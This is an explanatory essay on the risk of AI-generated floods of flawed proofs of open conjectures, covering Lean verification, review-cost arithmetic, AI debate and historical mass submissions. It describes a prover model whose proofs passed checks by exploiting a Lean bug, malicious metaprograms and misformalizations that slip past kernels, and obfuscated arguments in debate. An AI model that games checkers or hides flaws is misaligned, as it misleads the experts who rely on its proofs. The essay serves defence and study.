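# Flooding mathematics with flawed proofs of open conjectures

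## What a formal proof guarantees and what a flood of flawed proofs would be

Flooding mathematics with flawed proofs is a possible way to attack, or accidentally disable, the process by which mathematicians establish what is true. Someone would have AI systems write many convincing proofs of open problems, with errors that are hard to spot, and leave experts to find the errors. Until recently AI systems could not write such proofs, but by mid-2026 they could. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions are not online, at least one of four systems gave an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

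### Prose proofs and formal proofs

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that people have reason to believe but cannot yet prove. The Collatz conjecture, for example, is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. A computer can confirm this for many starting numbers, but infinitely many will remain, so only a proof can establish it.

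Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits David Hilbert with the strict definition of proof. A proof, in this sense, is a finite sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. Almost no mathematicians write proofs this way. They publish prose proofs, which leave out the steps they expect a trained reader to fill in. A journal editor sends the manuscript to referees, experts who volunteer to read it and get little credit. If they find no error, the journal publishes the paper, and over the following years other people use the result, which tests it further.

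Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) borrows an account of deduction from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in which a prover tries to establish a claim and a skeptic withholds belief until the argument compels it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), by the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton, makes a related point that they first published with Alan Perlis in 1979. On their view, people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and reuse, which depends on scarce human attention. Here, a hidden flaw means an error that invalidates the claimed result and that a competent reader is likely to miss. A likely place for one in a prose proof is a step that the author skipped and the reader assumed was routine.

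*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program that provides a language for them and checks them step by step. Examples include Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, the one most mathematicians use, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can cite any of them. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of what graduate students learn.

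For decades, formal proofs were few because they took so much labour to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. AI can therefore produce formal proofs in bulk too, so it matters exactly what the computer has checked when it accepts one.

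### What the machine checks

AXLE's *verify proof*, the documentation of a commercial checking service, has a conveniently small example, the theorem that the order of addition makes no difference:

```lean
theorem add_comm (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by sorry
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that a + b equals b + a for natural numbers a and b. The proof belongs after `:=`, but so far there is only `sorry`, a placeholder that lets the file run with a warning. To complete the proof, the author replaces `by sorry` with `Nat.add_comm a b`.

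That replacement is a proof term. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of type `Nat`. The library theorem `Nat.add_comm` holds for every pair of natural numbers, and applying it to a and b gives an object whose type is a + b = b + a. The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks whether each step is valid, computes this type and accepts the proof because it matches the statement. If the author had written `Nat.add_comm b a`, the object would have had the type b + a = a + b, and the kernel would have rejected it, although a human referee would have accepted it.

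Few people write proof terms by hand. They use tactics, commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", which Lean runs to build the term. The code for elaboration, the process that turns a readable file into the kernel's sparse language, is large and has bugs. But *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a tactic doesn't need to be trusted, because it has to produce a term, and the kernel can check that term however the tactic arrived at it. The developers of Rocq follow the same design, known as the de Bruijn criterion, which keeps the trusted code small however complicated the rest becomes. This design also makes it easy to check a proof independently. Lean's kernel is written in C++, and the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* mentions independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself that can recheck the same terms.

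Proofs in Lean start from the rules of its logic and three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has one. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they have been grouped into classes. An author can add further axioms, and Lean cannot check whether they are true. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's manual, assumes a false statement as an axiom and uses it to prove in a single line that 2 = 5. The placeholder `sorry` also relies on an axiom, one that can prove any statement. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells users to accept only the three standard ones.

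### What a person must still judge

This procedure doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one anybody meant. For addition, a reader can see that immediately. Kevin Buzzard's post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a harder case, a short Lean definition named after Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The definition looks right and compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel will never accept a proof of this statement, but it would accept a proof of its negation. Someone could publish that proof as a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and every step in it would be valid. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended theorem is called a misformalization.

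So the first thing a reader still has to trust is the statement, along with every definition it depends on. The *Lean Language Reference* adds that users also rely on whoever wrote the imported libraries to have checked that their theorems mean what they should. For one set of AI-written proofs from August 2026, Kallel (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, counted 20.6 megabytes of machine-checked proof against 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people had to audit, a ratio of 379 to 1. Kallel is a business consultant and the count covers a single collection, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much work the kernel saves. The statements in that collection are slower to audit than their size suggests, since they introduced 218 new definitions where they might have used Mathlib's. Taylor found that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check the formal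 versions of his own papers, but a referee checking a stranger's definitions would start out knowing less about the material.

A formal proof guarantees only the formal statement it proves. Many AI-written papers now pair a prose proof with a Lean file, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn against treating the Lean file as a guarantee that the prose proof is correct. An AI system that translates a prose argument into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the prose may still be wrong. This matters a good deal to anyone who wants to reuse the method, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

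The second thing to trust is the checker. A soundness bug is a programming error that lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. DeMillo and Lipton recount that in 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. An attacker can also use metaprograms, which are code in a Lean file that changes how Lean reads the file or what it sends to the kernel. Tactics are metaprograms, and so is much of the notation that makes Lean readable. They are harmless as long as the kernel checks what they produce, but a malicious one can add a theorem without the kernel checking it. The Lean developers supply a separate program, lean4checker, that catches this by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. Rechecking doesn't help if a metaprogram has changed the statement itself. For example, it could redefine a symbol so that a line that looks like a + b = b + a reaches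 the kernel as something else.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain ordinary mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and recommends checking them with Comparator, a tool that builds the proof in isolation and compares the result with a statement that someone else wrote.

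The axioms are the third thing to check, and much the easiest. Lean prints the list of axioms a proof uses, which should be short, and mathematicians have long agreed on the standard ones. A flaw in an otherwise complete formal proof has to be in one of these three places, whereas a flaw in a prose proof can be in any line.

### The flooding strategy

A flood is more claimed proofs than a community's experts can check, whether or not anyone intends harm. As a strategy, flooding works only if proofs are easy to produce, flaws are hard to find, and experts feel obliged to look.

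The first condition already holds. DeMillo and Lipton put the marginal cost of a machine-written argument at zero. That is an exaggeration given the First Proof figures, but a few hundred dollars is little compared with the cost of a week of a specialist's time. A deceiver would pay even less, because the proofs would only have to look correct.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which an AI system writes 100 research papers a day. Its user spends every day checking them, mostly confirms work that was already correct, and may still miss the one paper with a subtle error. An effective flood could therefore consist largely of correct proofs, because checking them exhausts the reader. The essay's remedy is to prefer ten papers a year with formal proofs attached. Formal proof reduces the reader's work because a machine checks each line, and people need to examine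 only the statement, the checker and the axioms.

The sense of obligation is the least certain of the three. Mathematicians received purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis by email for many years, as Tao notes, and number theory carried on, presumably because few recipients felt obliged to find the mistake. DeMillo and Lipton would make it a general rule that whoever produces a result has to show that it deserves attention, and that posting files online creates no duty to read them. This rule works well for claims from anonymous strangers, but less well when the claim comes from a respected source or concerns the recipient's own problem. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher reports that working through an AI proof of a problem they had posed delayed their other work. Refusing to look can also leave correct proofs unconfirmed. The website that collects Paul Erdős's open problems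 had dozens of AI-written submissions by August 2026. Many were probably correct, Tao judged, but no expert had come forward to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them had said that they were not qualified to.

### Who might cause one

In December 2025 Jason Rute, a former mathematician, opened a discussion titled *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* on the Lean community's forum. One participant, Timothy Chow, pointed out that "adversary" can mean several things and that nobody can defend against every kind of adversary at once.

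Chow's most formidable case is a nation-state that wants others to believe a strange new cryptographic design is provably secure. It has money, expertise and patience, and could look for an unpublished soundness bug or plant a misformalization deep in a chain of definitions. One well-placed false theorem would be enough, so it might not want a flood, though a flood would help hide the theorem.

Chow's second adversary is an AI model that is not malicious but is fluent and good at finding and exploiting subtle bugs. The forum already had an example from April 2025, when Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean, were invalid. They relied on a bug in a 2024 version of Lean that could count a failed step as finished without a warning. The bug was gone in a later version, and printing the axioms would have exposed the gap. Training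 rewards a model for producing files that pass the check, as these did.

The third is a person who will not admit to being wrong. Such people have long been a nuisance, and AI now helps them write better prose. Buzzard complained in the thread that they read no guidance and simply believe a language model, which has been trained to flatter them. Rute was somewhat reassured that they generally could not get a Lean file to compile, and thought adversarial use of Lean was rare so far. That was a year ago, before AI systems could reliably turn research papers into Lean.

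Chow's three leave out the honest bulk producer, who believes in the results and releases them faster than anyone can read them. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, 2026 is the obvious example. DeMillo and Lipton call it pollution, but that doesn't require an intent to deceive. The motive matters little to a specialist with forty unread manuscripts, except that an honest producer can be asked to slow down, add formal proofs or withdraw what fails.

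As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of anyone deliberately flooding mathematicians with flawed proofs. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) comes closest to a warning. Paper mills are businesses that fabricate research papers and sell authorship, and one estimate cited in the paper is that they account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences. Dolores-Cuenca suggests that an AI version for mathematics could generate plausible questions in bulk, attempt them all and write up whatever succeeded. Deliberate cheating on a small scale is easier to find. In November 2024, a member of the Lean forum built a site where users could post problems and have a machine check the solutions, and others soon exploited it. That same month, another member proposed paying rewards for Lean proofs, and forum members quickly came up with ways to collect the money without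 proving anything.

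## Why finding a flaw can cost more than producing the proof

Until recently, writing twenty pages of research mathematics took weeks or months, and few people spent that long on an argument they didn't believe in, so many bad papers never reached a referee. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), peer review, citation and journal prestige all depended on that effort, and they lose much of their power to separate good work from bad once papers become easy to produce. AI has reduced the work of writing a paper much more than the work of checking one. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for research mathematicians, notes that such a system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it.

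### What each valid result costs

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the experts' side of this. An automatic filter sorts the submissions, and experts read whatever it lets through. Let p be the share of submissions that are valid. The true negative rate, TNR, is the share of invalid submissions that the filter rejects, and the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. For each valid result that gets past the filter, the number of expert reviews is

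1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the review of the valid result itself, and the fraction is the number of invalid submissions that come through with it.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 submissions are valid, so p is 2%. Without a filter, experts read all 1,000, or 50 papers per valid result. A filter that rejects 60% of invalid submissions (TNR) and 5% of valid ones (FNR), roughly what Nie and colleagues' own AI filter achieved on research-level problems, passes 19 valid submissions and 392 invalid ones. Experts then read 411 papers, or about 22 per valid result. If someone adds 19,000 flawed papers, p drops to 0.1%, the filter passes 7,600 of the new papers, and experts read about 422 papers per valid result.

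| Valid share (p) | Filter | Expert reviews per valid result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 50 |
| 2% | TNR 60%, FNR 5% | 22 |
| 0.1% | none | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | TNR 60%, FNR 5% | 422 |
| 0.1% | TNR 98%, FNR 5% | 22 |

An attacker gains most by lowering p, the valid share of submissions. Hiding the flaws better also helps, because it lowers the TNR, but the gain is limited. At worst, a filter that now stops 60% of flawed papers would stop none, and experts would read two and a half times as many flawed papers. The valid share, however, can keep falling toward zero. Once p is small, halving it doubles the cost, and anyone who can generate papers can halve it by doubling the number of submissions. To bring the cost back to 22, the filter would have to stop 98% of flawed papers without rejecting any more valid ones.

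Kallel, writing about formal proofs, describes the same imbalance as two rates. If a claim costs g to generate, people can produce up to their budget divided by g. If an audit takes a hours and a field's experts have H hours to spare, they can audit H/a claims. AI pushes g towards zero but barely changes a or H. If a field can spare 2,000 hours a year and each review takes 16 hours, it can complete 125 reviews a year. The 7,600 extra papers in the example would then take about 61 years to review.

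The formula is based on the assumption that experts never make mistakes, which is optimistic when the flaws are hidden. During the flood, experts receive about 420 flawed papers for each valid one. A referee who misses one flaw in a hundred would accept about four false results for every true one, compared with one false result for every five true ones before the flood.

### Why length hides an error

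Reviews take days because a proof can fail at any step. If a proof has 1,000 steps and one is false, a referee who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. If ten steps were false, checking 50 would give the referee about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

*The Shape of Math To Come* calculates that an AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. On average it would make ten errors in a proof of that length. If its accuracy rises to 99.9% a step, the average falls to one error, and over a third of its proofs have none. But a spot check that would expose a typical flawed proof 40% of the time at the lower accuracy may do so only 5% of the time at the higher one. So as AI systems improve, flawed proofs become rarer, but their flaws take more work to find.

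Real referees slow down where the argument looks difficult, and human authors usually give them hints, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph that the author has clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls these hints natural friction. AI-written proofs can lack it, so that the hard steps read as smoothly as the routine ones. *AI co-mathematician* also notes that mathematicians tend to take a well-typeset document as a sign of rigour, and language models typeset well whether or not the logic holds. A referee without reliable cues is closer to the random checker in the example.

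Reading such a paper is also unrewarding. *The Shape of Math To Come* quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that he feels much less motivated to read a paper properly when its author was aiming for something plausible and did not believe it was true.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

If a referee can't find the flaw, a second AI system could look for it. Research on AI debate has studied when that works. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. One system defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, its opponent picks a claim to dispute, and they continue until the dispute is narrow enough for a human judge to settle. This works only if the honest side knows which claim to dispute.

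In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles, arguing about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Such an argument has a few false steps among too many to search, and neither debater knows which steps are false. The dishonest debater can build one without deliberately planting an error, by relying on many plausible intermediate claims that might well be false if the conclusion is.

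Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably tell could narrow the range and factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could see that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. For their physics questions, though, they found no way to distinguish the obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Almost every step they checked in the dishonest arguments was correct, as was every step they checked in the honest ones.

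A mathematical equivalent would be a proof that rests on 200 plausible lemmas, one of them false, where the AI system that wrote it can't identify which. Questioning the system wouldn't help, because it would defend the false lemma in the same way as the true ones. Readers of a claimed proof of an open conjecture are also worse off than the debaters, who knew that the conclusion was wrong and therefore that there was a flaw to find.

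Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve on this by changing who has to find the flaw. A prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover cannot show that the estimator's doubts are misplaced, and the estimator wins.

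The drawback is that the prover can lose even with a correct argument, because the method only accepts stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. Stability is hard to define correctly, even for specialists. An early version of the paper defined it with the wrong kind of probability, which made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

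In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) work out how much checking an argument needs. Suppose a claim is true if most papers on a subject support it, and a debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the debater must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper picked at random from those said to support the claim therefore has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of being misreported. They measure the checking needed by fractional block sensitivity, which is one divided by the highest chance of finding an error that a checker can guarantee with one random pick. For this argument it is 4.

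A proof is much more sensitive, because its conclusion depends on every step. If one of n steps may be false, the best guaranteed chance of finding it by checking a single step is 1/n, so the sensitivity is n. Li and colleagues prove that no debate protocol can avoid this limit if human judgment is the only way to find out whether a step is right. By their bound, a checker needs at least 900 such judgments to be right 95% of the time about a 1,000-step proof, even with help from an honest debater. Debate therefore saves hardly any work on a proof, though it can save a great deal when the evidence is redundant.

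If an AI opponent can judge individual steps as well as a person can, it can make all 900 judgments and bring only the bad step to the human judge. Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, works this way, but the proof's author has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, which rules out most prose proofs.

### What formal proof changes

A formal proof is written out in that way, and the proof assistant's kernel checks every step in place of the judge, so the length of a proof no longer makes an error harder to catch.

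This raises the TNR in the formula to 100% for flaws in the steps of a proof. The fraction disappears, leaving one review per valid result whatever the value of p. If the attacker's 19,000 papers had to come with formal proofs of the theorems they claim, a computer would reject them and no expert would need to open one. The requirement also moves the work from the reader to the author. Nie and colleagues note that formalizing research proofs still takes considerable resources. A false theorem has no formal proof, so the checker could accept one only if it had a bug.

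The formula gives a higher number of reviews if submitters also write the formal statements. Suppose that one flawed submission in ten comes with a valid proof of the wrong statement. The TNR is then 90%, and with p at 0.1% experts face about 101 reviews per valid result. They only have to review the statements, but even that isn't trivial. One result in the collection Kallel measured is a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups and the algebras built from them. Its statement takes up 223 lines of Lean, which Kallel estimates the right person could read in an afternoon. Four weeks after publication there had been a critique, a rebuttal and an argument about who had written the critique, but Kallel found no public verdict from a specialist who had read the 223 lines. Kallel also points out that referees used to check the statement as they read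 a prose proof line by line. With a formal proof, someone has to check the statement separately.

In theory, a checker doesn't need to read all of a formal proof either. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, showed how to rewrite any formal proof so that a few random spot checks are enough. Computer scientists now call the result a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. The rewriting turns the proof into a table of values of polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree in relatively few places, just as two different straight lines meet in at most one point. Any table offered for a false theorem therefore has inconsistencies across a large share of its entries, and random checks are likely to hit one.

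Rewriting a proof of length N this way takes about N^(1+ε) steps, for any positive ε, and the checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of N. Babai and colleagues remark that the logarithm of even the number of particles in the visible universe is below 300, and they imagined one reliable PC monitoring a herd of unreliable supercomputers. With the later PCP theorem, as *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains, a checker can reach high confidence by reading a constant number of bits, however long the proof is. In *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n) for Circuit-SAT via Code-to-PCP Holography* (2026), the rewritten proof is also short, growing only slightly faster than the problem size n, and each round of checks catches a false claim at least half the time. Twenty independent rounds would miss a false claim less than once in a million times,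 whereas the referee who checked 50 of 1,000 ordinary steps missed the error 95% of the time.

PCPs are of little practical use against a flood of mathematical papers. A PCP starts from a formal proof, so it doesn't help with proofs written in prose, and a kernel can already check a formal proof in full. A PCP also doesn't settle what a statement means. Babai and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because a checker who reads only a few places could accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem without noticing. They therefore require the statement to be in an error-correcting code, which makes small alterations detectable.

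### Two accounts of abundance

*The Shape of Math To Come* describes a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. With p at 99% and no filter, the review-cost formula gives 1.01 reviews per valid result, which is close to ideal. But at two days a paper, a reviewer would need 200 working days to read one day's output, and nobody can safely build on a paper until someone has read it.

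In the essay, the number theorist Alex Kontorovich then argues that the system would be unusable even at 99.999% accuracy, which seems too strong. Mathematicians already use a literature that contains errors, as he concedes, and how much an error rate matters depends on how many unchecked results a new theorem relies on. At 99% accuracy, a theorem that uses ten unchecked papers has a 90% chance that all ten are right, and one that uses 70 has about an even chance. At 99.999%, the chance for 70 papers is better than 99.9%. Kontorovich replies that readers can judge the reliability of human papers from the exposition, the techniques and the care with edge cases, but have no basis for judging when 100 polished papers a day come from one source.

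The thought experiment is more convincing as a description of an attack. These percentages assume that errors fall at random, as an honest system's might. An attacker could put the one flawed paper where many others would build on it, and use the 99 correct ones to earn readers' trust.

Tao's argument applies even when the proofs are correct. Once a proof is found, people have to verify it, explain it, persuade the community to absorb it and work it into the textbooks. AI speeds up the first stages much more than the last, so proofs pile up in between, which Tao calls proof indigestion. Journals, hiring, prizes and rules for assigning credit are all based on the assumption that proofs are scarce. Tao made the argument conditional on AI becoming able to do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and within two months OpenAI's October release provided something like a test of it. In *Mathematics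 and AI*, Goldberg (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, notes that the release contains claimed solutions to 372 major problems. Goldberg expects the results to be true, because people can and will check the Lean versions, but thinks it remains to be seen whether the manuscripts contain proofs that anyone can learn from.

Kontorovich and Tao therefore disagree about how much formal proof would solve. Kontorovich considers a result safe to use if it has a formal proof and a statement he can read. In Tao's account, formal proof only relieves the shortage of verification, and a proof that no human can explain is still incomplete. Kontorovich is largely right about the narrower problem of hidden flaws, provided people do read the statements. But a flaw in a prose proof could stay hidden for a long time if nobody takes the time to understand the proof.

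### When experts can ignore the flood

These burdens all fall on people who agree to read the proofs. Goldberg declines to, saying, "I certainly don't plan to be a line-checker for AI proofs." In *Blog posts from 2026* (2026), the set theorist Asaf Karagila reports that a month after the OpenAI release, most of the people Karagila had talked to were in no particular rush to read the papers. If experts don't read unsolicited proofs, sending them a flood of flawed ones wastes only the attacker's money.

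With p at 0.1%, a reader who rejects every submission without review is right 99.9% of the time but finds no correct proofs, which is why Nie and colleagues don't judge filters by their accuracy. It makes more sense to filter submissions by source. In the worked example, if the 19,000 flawed papers come from strangers and the original 1,000 from people with some standing in the field, a reader who ignores strangers brings p back up to 2%. But that reader also misses any correct proof by an unknown mathematician. An attacker can defeat this policy only by getting flawed papers into the group that experts still read, for example by using the names of established researchers or by building up a record of correct work.

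The policy is harder to keep up when a paper comes with a formal proof. Kallel observes that a certificate makes a claim difficult to dismiss, even if nobody has checked that the formal statement means what it should. The policy is harder still to keep up for someone whose own problem is involved. OpenAI's release included a claimed solution to a question about the Partition Principle, a statement in set theory related to the axiom of choice, and Karagila is well known for an interest in the principle. Three people had asked about the announcement before Karagila was out of bed the next morning. Karagila declined to read the Lean proof and said so publicly, and some commentators took that as a reason to disregard everything else Karagila had written about the release.

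Some people also have to decide whether a claimed proof is right. A journal editor must accept or reject a submission, and the keeper of a list of open problems must decide whether to mark one as solved. For users of cryptography, a wrong answer could be dangerous. The collection that Kallel examined includes a claim about how hard the closest vector problem is, and some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on that problem being hard. Kallel recommends that specialists examine the formal statement of any such claim before anyone relies on it, even if it comes with a certificate. An attacker who wanted to waste experts' time would do best to target questions like this one, where somebody has to read the submissions.

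## How mathematicians have settled mass submissions and disputed proofs

In 1908, the Göttingen Academy of Sciences became the judge of a large prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which obliged it to read submissions. Thousands of attempts followed, making the prize the closest historical parallel to a flood of flawed proofs. The other four cases in the table each began with a single claim by a professional mathematician.

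| Claim | Length | Who checked it | How long it took | What ended the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, prize entries from 1908 | a postcard to 82 pages | mainly one Berlin physician, later university assistants | entries arrived for decades | Andrew Wiles's proof, which won the prize in 1997 |
| P ≠ NP, Deolalikar, 2010 | 102 pages | about a dozen specialists, with many online helpers | under two weeks | three serious flaws, but no retraction |
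| Kepler conjecture, Hales, 1998 | about 250 pages and 3 gigabytes of code and data | 12 referees, then a formalization team | over four years, then eleven more | a formal proof in 2014 |
| abc conjecture, Mochizuki, 2012 | about 500 pages | journal referees, and separately Scholze and Stix | over seven years to acceptance | publication in 2021 did not end it |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, 1990 | 2 pages, then 18 | Carlos Simpson | 15 years from counterexample to concession | Voevodsky accepted in 2013 that it was false |

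### The Wolfskehl Prize

Paul Wolfskehl, a doctor who turned to mathematics, left 100,000 marks to whoever first proved that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *Conflitos entre matemáticos profissionais e amadores* (Schubring, 2017) puts the prize at about 1.6 million euros in today's money. Schubring, who used the Göttingen Academy's archive, estimates that about 100 attempted proofs arrived in the first year. The figure of 621 often given in popular accounts includes letters of inquiry. The Academy registered 70 attempts the next year and 63 in 1910, and the total over the decades may have been about 5,000. *Fermat History* cites a 1912 booklet for a higher early figure of more than 1,000 false proofs published between 1908 and 1912. If that is right, many authors never sent their work to Göttingen.

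The Academy tried to limit its reading by considering only work already published in a journal or on sale as a book, not manuscripts. It would not award the prize until two years after publication, so that other mathematicians had time to object. Authors got round the print rule by paying for their own booklets, some as short as seven pages, or by publishing in insurance magazines, a railway engineers' journal and a newspaper supplement. Even so, only about 1,400 entries met the formal conditions between 1908 and 1943.

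Göttingen's mathematicians were reluctant to referee, so the Academy sent entries to Berlin. Many went to Albert Fleck, a practising physician who had studied mathematics for eight semesters. His desk became known as the Fermat clinic. The journal *Archiv der Mathematik und Physik* also asked Fleck to review attempts. It published 111 reviews between 1909 and 1911, 97 of them by Fleck, then stopped without giving a reason. Lipke (1912), in *Shorter Notices*, found nothing of value in any of the 111 attempts and sorted most of the errors into ten types, all about equally common. For example, some authors proved a statement and then used its converse, and others assumed without proof that a complicated fraction was a whole number.

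Benno Lind's 45-page monograph of 1910 was harder to deal with than most because much of it was a sound survey of earlier results. According to Schubring, Fleck judged the first 26 equations correct but already known, and found errors from equation 27 onward. Lipke reports that one of Lind's false claims was that, for every odd prime n, if x and a leave the same remainder when divided by 3, then xⁿ and aⁿ leave the same remainder when divided by 9. For x = 4, a = 1 and n = 5, the remainders are 7 and 1. This counterexample takes a minute to check, but Fleck first had to find the line that was wrong.

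Even a famous mathematician could submit a flawed proof. Ferdinand Lindemann had proved in 1882 that π is transcendental, meaning it is not the root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The Munich Academy, of which he was a member, printed his 66-page attempt to prove Fermat's theorem, and he followed it with an 82-page book. Fleck easily found errors in both.

The best-known story about the prize concerns Edmund Landau, who took over the correspondence in Göttingen soon after 1909. He supposedly printed a reply form with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and had students fill them in. *Fermat History* gives the wording and calls the story well known, without citing a source, and Simon Singh also tells it in a book excerpted on the web page *Wolfskehl Prize*. The form saved Landau from writing letters and from looking for a second mistake, since one is enough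 to invalidate a proof, but a student still had to find the first. By the 1970s the Academy's secretary was returning obvious nonsense immediately and passing the rest to a research assistant, who had three or four letters a month to answer.

Wiles announced a proof in 1993. A referee found a gap, Wiles repaired it with Richard Taylor's help, and the proof was published in 1995. The Academy paid the prize in 1997, after its two-year wait, but inflation and currency reforms had reduced it to about 75,000 Deutschmarks, according to the University of St Andrews' *27th June*.

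Institutions had dealt with amateur proofs before, in smaller numbers, from people trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. The Paris Academy stopped reading these in 1775. The Prussian education ministry kept reading them, and from 1828 its adviser August Crelle explained to authors where they had gone wrong, although some responded with new versions containing new errors. Crelle could be patient because there were few authors. Schubring counted only 40 between 1820 and 1890. Lindemann's theorem of 1882 implied that the construction was impossible, so officials could then safely reject any attempt unread. Nobody can safely do that with a proof of an open conjecture, because it might be correct.

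### Deolalikar's proof that P ≠ NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but by 2010 nobody had proved it. Claimed proofs were common, and specialists ignored most of them.

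On August 7, 2010, a blog published a draft of a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, which Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, had sent privately to a few specialists. The first version had 63 pages, and a 102-page version soon followed. The next day, Lipton (2010), in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?*, called it a serious proof and mentioned Deolalikar's position and earlier research. Stephen Cook, who first formulated the P versus NP question, had already called it a relatively serious claim in an email, according to Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review*.

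*The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd* (Lipton and Regan, 2013) gives a first-hand account of the following days. Regan started reading on the evening of August 8 and within about forty minutes suspected that the class of problems the paper treated as P was really a smaller one. Regan posted the doubt on Lipton's blog, but replies to two earlier comments pushed it far down the page and nobody answered. By August 10 there were hundreds of comments, and *Update on Deolalikar's Proof that P≠NP* (Lipton, 2010) reported that a group including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao was organizing the work. The group moved the main objections to a wiki.

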